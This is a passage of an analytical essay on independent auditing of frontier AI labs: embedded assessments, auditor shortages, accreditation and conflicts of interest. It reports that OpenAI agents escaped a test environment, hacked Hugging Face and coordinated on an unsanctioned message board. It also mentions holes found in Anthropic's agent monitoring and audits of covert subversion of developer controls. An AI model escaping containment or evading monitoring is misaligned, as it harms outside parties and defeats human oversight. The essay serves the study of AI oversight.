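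A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The lab puts in the model, the auditor puts in the prompts and the probe, and only results that both have agreed to release come out. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

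An enclave is better suited to reperformance, where the auditor knows in advance what to run, than to investigation. The specialist who found that a probe ran only on the opening prompt had to read the code and question it. An enclave that returned only the share of flagged transcripts would have confirmed the lab's figure without revealing this.

Auditors could instead work at the lab, which is the idea behind embedded assessments. They would use the lab's computers, look at whatever seems odd and leave with only their notes. Companies planning a merger do something similar with clean rooms, where a few people examine confidential files under controlled conditions.

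### The first embedded assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to GovAI. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

The second followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident lasted several days, and the agents coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

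Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could read what the main model involved had written but could not query it, so they could not change a prompt to see whether it would act differently. They also could not examine or steer its activations. GovAI adds that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

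Restrictions on what the investigators could examine probably affected the result more than redactions did. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### The terms now in force

Both companies have since agreed to longer assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six members of METR's team at Anthropic have company equipment and desks. OpenAI has four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of several of their assessments, and one of them, Transluce, has published its terms in detail.

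| Assessment | Scope | Publication | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Possible through internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not named in the access OpenAI lists, which includes training checkpoints and data |
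| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes, and OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not named. METR can sample from checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Not named. Transluce can read raw chains of thought |
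| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire publishes some findings | Yes, as the main subject |

Goodfire's assessment is the only one of these built around model internals, and it is the least like an audit. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could make OpenAI's models safer, but it may not give regulators an independent check on a probe.

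The other three could involve some white-box work. Apollo Research will have the tools and computing power for independent tests. Transluce can request more access during its work. OpenAI decides on those requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. For example, if OpenAI refused the access needed to check a steering result, the auditor could at least report the refusal.

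Auditors' access to people is also limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

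Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But suppose an engineer mentions that the team tried 12 probes and reported the best one. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could still check it with the records of the other 11. Without them, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

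METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

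Readers therefore know that the published evidence is incomplete, which is much better than not knowing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. If a safety claim depended on a disputed steering experiment, a second expert would want to see the data rather than just a list of redactions.

### Why access is not evidence

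A lab could defend a safety claim by pointing out that outsiders had employee-like access to its systems. A regulator would then know what the outsiders could have checked, but not what they did check or what they found, since people with access to all of a company's code may never open the file that contains the error.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in comments reported by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations could achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

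When auditors get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even full access to the released model's weights would have come too late.

Apollo Research defends audits in which a third party reviews a developer's sensitive internals and makes only its conclusion public, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. This can work, but readers need a reason to trust the conclusion beyond the auditor's name, and the auditor can often give one safely. For example, it could report that it re-ran the lab's probe on 500 prompts of its own, using the released model, and that the probe missed 40% of the planted cases. A regulator would learn a great deal from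 that report, and it would reveal very little to competitors.

Limited access weakens a clean result much more than it weakens the discovery of a fault. In March, one person working for three weeks showed that Anthropic's monitoring had holes, but the same work would not have been enough to show that it had none. If an auditor could only query the model, it would be misleading to report that the audit found no problems with the lab's interpretability evidence, because nobody outside the lab has tested that evidence.

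## The shortage of qualified people and proposals to fill it

Access helps only if an auditor has people who can use it. Irwin reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) that there are not enough of them for the strictest audit laws US lawmakers are considering. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that very few people can answer either the technical questions or the related questions about how labs govern themselves.

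### How many people do this work

METR has about 35 staff, six of whom now have employee-like access at Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to become many times larger but could not find the people, although it offers salaries of up to $503,000. The Chinese finance site 金融界 relayed the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Apollo Research has committed six people to its assessment at OpenAI. AVERI, which designs standards for audits, sought $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million by January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The $13 million budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including costs other than salaries.

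Governments employ more people but pay them less. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised most research and engineering jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, and the top of that range was well under half of METR's highest salary. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff that year, including lawyers, economists and administrators. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures may have changed since.

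Governments also struggle to fill technical jobs in general. A committee of British MPs reported in 2025 that the civil service did not fill about half of the digital and data roles it advertised in 2024.

Total staff numbers do not show how many people at these organisations can check a probe or a steering experiment, because staff also test models for dangerous capabilities, write policy and run computer systems. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's employees work directly on evaluating models. That is a guess, but a regulator that plans to rely on an evaluator's verdict about interpretability evidence should ask how many of the evaluator's staff have re-run such experiments before.

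### What the new laws would require

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI companies, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Irwin describes one law that has passed in the US and several proposals that have not.

| Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 | What auditors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Passed in July | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises |
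| Massachusetts: part of the Mass Wins Act | In conference in the state legislature | Audit compliance every year, and evaluate models for catastrophic risk about every four months |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In the House, and unlikely to pass in this Congress | Audit how the largest AI companies monitor and reduce risks, and judge whether the leading developers' practices are good enough |
| Federal bill from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer | Text not yet released | Audit companies, with the government doing some of the work at first |

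The laws differ in how much auditors would need to know about interpretability. Under the Illinois law, if a company has promised to examine a model's internals before release, the auditor mainly has to find out whether it did. An auditor who must decide whether a company's practices are good enough also has to judge whether the examination could have found a problem. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) describes even the Illinois law as relying on a profession that does not exist.

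The Massachusetts proposal would need far more people. Suppose that it covered five developers, each with three risk evaluations a year, and that each evaluation took as much work as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months:

$$5\times 3\times\frac{6\times 4}{12}=30\text{ people working full time}$$

That is nearly as many people as METR employs. Apollo Research is studying only whether models subvert their developers' controls, so an evaluation that also covered biological or cyber risks would need more people. But later evaluations of the same developer should take less work, because the team would already know its systems. At AVERI's planned cost per person, 30 people would cost about $14 million a year, which is consistent with Barnes's view that money is not the main obstacle. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, said continuous auditing is "a really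 intensive ask" but not impossible.

Lawmakers may not create demand for qualified auditors. California's SB 1047, which proposed mandatory third-party audits, failed in 2024, and New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law. Voluntary commitments have created some demand. Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But people who might train for this work cannot know whether the jobs will last, and that uncertainty could keep the field small.

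### Government auditors, permanently or for a few years

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to carry out the most sensitive white-box evaluations and leave more routine audits to private firms. They estimate that a public body in the US or EU would need hundreds of staff for this work. They looked at how many people regulate industries such as aviation and nuclear energy, then scaled the numbers to the US market for generative AI, which was worth about $25 billion in 2024. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, because the size of an industry does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

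A different calculation gives a similar answer. They expect some audits to need up to a dozen people to collect evidence about a single threat. For four threats at five developers, that makes up to 240 people if all the audits run at once. The number would fall if one team could cover several developers in turn.

Public bodies have some advantages for work on model internals. Their staff can hold security clearances, and they do not depend on a lab for their next contract. Because there are few leading labs, a public body might also be able to examine all of them, which would be impractical with thousands of companies. The best objection is that public bodies may struggle to hire and keep qualified people. Irwin reports that most people working on audit proposals in the US expect bureaucracy to make government too slow, and politics to obstruct the funding and staffing of such a large programme.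 The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can recruit such people, but not that every government would, or that the staff would stay.

Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she is writing with Beyer would have the government do some of the audits while private auditors build up capacity. This would avoid one mistake the EU made with medical devices, where stricter rules took effect before there were enough assessors to apply them. However, the government would hire from the same small field as the private auditors. If it recruited ten people from METR, the country would have no more auditors than before, and METR would be less able to expand.

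Such a bill would therefore work better if the government recruited mainly from universities and the labs' own staff. The bill should also make the handover depend on how many private teams have shown they can do the work. A fixed date could arrive before any team is ready, and the transition could last indefinitely if the bill sets no test for ending it.

### What accreditation could certify

Some proposals would make it easier to tell who is qualified. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. Stein and colleagues also recommend accrediting auditors and penalising those who don't meet quality standards.

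Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers if governments required accreditation. The question is still worth asking, because readers of an audit report usually cannot check the work themselves. Requiring a certificate could at least stop a company from hiring just anyone who claims to be an auditor.

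Accreditation would also let larger firms into the field. Anthropic is already working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. These firms can assign far more people than METR. They also have experience of security, documentation and company procedures, which make up much of an audit. But a firm could earn a certificate in AI assurance for those skills without showing that any of its staff can tell a good probe from a bad one.

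The strongest objection is that there may not yet be enough settled knowledge to certify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify. An official certificate could make such claims look better tested than they are.

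An accrediting body could begin with skills it can already test, such as finding a planted error in a probe's code. A certificate could list the methods a team has shown it can check, and expire after a year or two because the methods change quickly. Running these tests would take interpretability specialists away from audits, though examiners could use the same test for many candidates.

### Training more people and sharing the ones who exist

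Training is the only one of these proposals mainly meant to increase the number of qualified people, but Irwin reports that it may take longer than many expect. Auditors need supervised practice as well as courses, and the people who would supervise them are also needed for audits.

Suppose eight experienced auditors each spend a quarter of their time training one newcomer for two years. During that time, the team loses the equivalent of two full-time auditors. Afterwards it has 16 auditors if all the newcomers stay, but 12 if half of them leave for better-paid jobs at labs, which gain four people without paying for their training. A government could reduce this risk by paying for the training and requiring trainees to spend a few years in public or nonprofit work afterwards, though that might put off some of the best candidates.

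Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, could spread skills faster. Labs have the most experienced staff, but someone who still works for a lab can't credibly audit it. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, includes a question about whether anyone on the team also works for the audited company or a direct competitor, so even a person on loan from a rival lab would raise a conflict. A safer option would be for a regulator's employee to spend six months with an evaluator, or with a university group that trains SAEs. The regulator would lose that person's work for six months but would then have someone who could question a lab's results.

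A shared pool of specialists would be the quickest way to cover interpretability in particular. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a list of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. An audit team does not need an interpretability specialist for all of its work. Suppose each of the 15 yearly evaluations in the earlier example needed two specialists for four weeks:

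$$15\times 2\times 4=120\text{ weeks of work a year}$$

Twenty specialists could do this by giving six weeks each, which a university might well allow. An evaluator that hired permanent specialists, however, might not have relevant work for them between audits.

The pool would have its own weaknesses. Several evaluations might need the same people at once, particularly if labs released models at around the same time. Labs might object to specialists who had recently seen a competitor's secrets. And if the same 20 people reviewed every lab, an error they all made would go unnoticed throughout the industry. Including statisticians from other fields and some specialists who are sceptical of current methods would reduce that risk.

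### Using AI to repeat analyses

Auditors already use AI because they cannot read all the evidence. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from their message board. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents and spent about $400,000 on it, nearly as much as AVERI planned to spend on one employee in a year.

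The investigators were not sure that the agents' answers were right, and they depended on OpenAI for access to the agents. They had to ask the company several times to raise their token limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by their last visit. OpenAI agreed, but a less cooperative company could slow an investigation by refusing.

AI agents could be especially useful for repeating interpretability experiments. An agent could re-run a lab's probe overnight with 36 prompt wordings, several layers and a range of thresholds, where a person might try only one new wording. It could also search the code for common errors, such as setting a threshold on individual tokens instead of whole replies. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety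 or close to a threshold. If replication were easier, they could check more of the ordinary results.

But an agent can make mistakes that look like competent work. An auditor can measure how often it does this by giving it code with planted faults. If it finds 18 of 20, its detection rate is probably between about 68% and 99%, a range too wide for a clean result to mean much. More planted faults would narrow the range, though they might still be easier to find than real ones. The auditor should also check a random sample of the places where the agent reported no problem.

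Choosing an agent is also difficult. The lab's own model might share a flaw with the one under investigation, or rate its developer's work too favorably. A competitor's model avoids those problems, but the lab may refuse to let its confidential data reach a competitor's servers. The auditor could instead run a model with public weights on the lab's computers, but it would be less capable.

Shared tools could save auditors from building their own each time. Jake Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what those systems can do. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. These checks suit precise claims, such as those in a mathematical proof. Nobody has defined deception by a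 model precisely enough for software to verify it, so auditors would still have to judge whether a deception probe detects deception. They would also need to keep some test cases out of the public tools.

### The case against METR

The field is so small that people with the skills to audit a lab often have friends there or have worked there. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

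Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. An accounting firm would normally treat an auditor as having a conflict of interest if the auditor had lived with or dated someone at the client, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Gyges also considers METR's staff of 35 far too small to check a company with thousands of employees, and notes that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

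The argument about money is more complicated. METR takes no cash from AI labs for its work but accepts free tokens from them for research. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR came out of, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

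*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports further ties between evaluators and AI labs. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading labs.

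METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluate their models. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic's case in its two reviews of the company's risk reports, which is some evidence of independence. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating both times, so the reviews don't show what it would do if it thought a release should not go ahead.

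The free tokens are the weakest objection, because every evaluator needs to run the models it evaluates, although METR could pay for the tokens it uses in unrelated research. The funding ties are indirect. The personal ties are more concerning because they could unintentionally affect how an evaluator words a finding or which doubts it pursues, but they do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong.

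Gyges also accuses METR of letting Anthropic compare it to a banking regulator. METR addressed a similar misunderstanding some years ago in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its role has grown a lot since then, so a new statement of what its presence at Anthropic does and does not guarantee would be useful.

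### Second opinions and disclosure

A second evaluator could help if it doesn't share the first one's ties, but the evaluators are also connected to each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that a METR board member who used to be its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded an AI insurance company that is among AVERI's funders. Bak-Coleman describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities, and evaluators. He stresses that his concern is the structure and how the public sees it, not the intentions of individuals.

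*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1 because its employment question covers only people who currently work for the audited company or a competitor. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer was still "no". Another METR employee had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention it. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well, and PNAS, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

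METR disclosed the job discussions itself. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts also covers such ties, but the checklist makes some of them easy to overlook. METR's own policy has a better test, which is whether publishing the full details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Learning that an evaluator hoped to work for the company would probably have that effect on many people.

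Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could make the shortage worse if they excluded too many people. A ban on anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the past four years would remove many of the people who know best how labs test their models. Disclosure can reveal conflicts without excluding anyone. Evaluators could disclose all lab employment, consulting and close relationships from the past four years, and keep people off an assessment only in the most serious cases, such as when someone is negotiating a job with the lab or has a partner who works there. OpenAI has terms on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for its embedded assessors.

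Working inside a lab can also create new ties. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and join the staff for Friday drinks, find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluation organisation could limit this by moving its people to a different lab every few months, but it would need more staff, and each new arrival would have to learn the lab's systems from the start.

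### Assessors who sell interpretability services

Goodfire has commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It will use its own interpretability platform in its work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the assessment because of it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

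These interests could affect its judgement in opposite ways. A company that wants more work from OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with it, while a company partly owned by Anthropic might have a reason to find fault with OpenAI, a rival. The two biases may not cancel out, because they could affect different findings.

Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer because it thought it could achieve more by staying separate, which is some evidence that it values its independence. Mowshowitz is also glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who check a developer's claims from those who add expertise or capacity to the developer's own assessments. Goodfire fits the second group much better because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

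To keep checks independent, the AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. An interpretability company could find these conditions hard to meet if labs are among its main customers.

The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to evaluators that offer their own tools. Apollo Research promotes a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents. An evaluator that develops a tool will know it better than anyone else but also has an incentive to believe it works. If a verdict depends on the evaluator's own tool, another team should measure how many planted problems it misses.

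Cotra recommends publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge whether an evaluator investigated properly. Labs would then find it harder to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that limited staff and commercial secrets prevent full publication, and METR did not release its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators also need time to publish the evidence, and outsiders need time to read it. Outsiders who review interpretability evidence need many of the same skills as the auditors, so universities would have to give some of their researchers time for this work.
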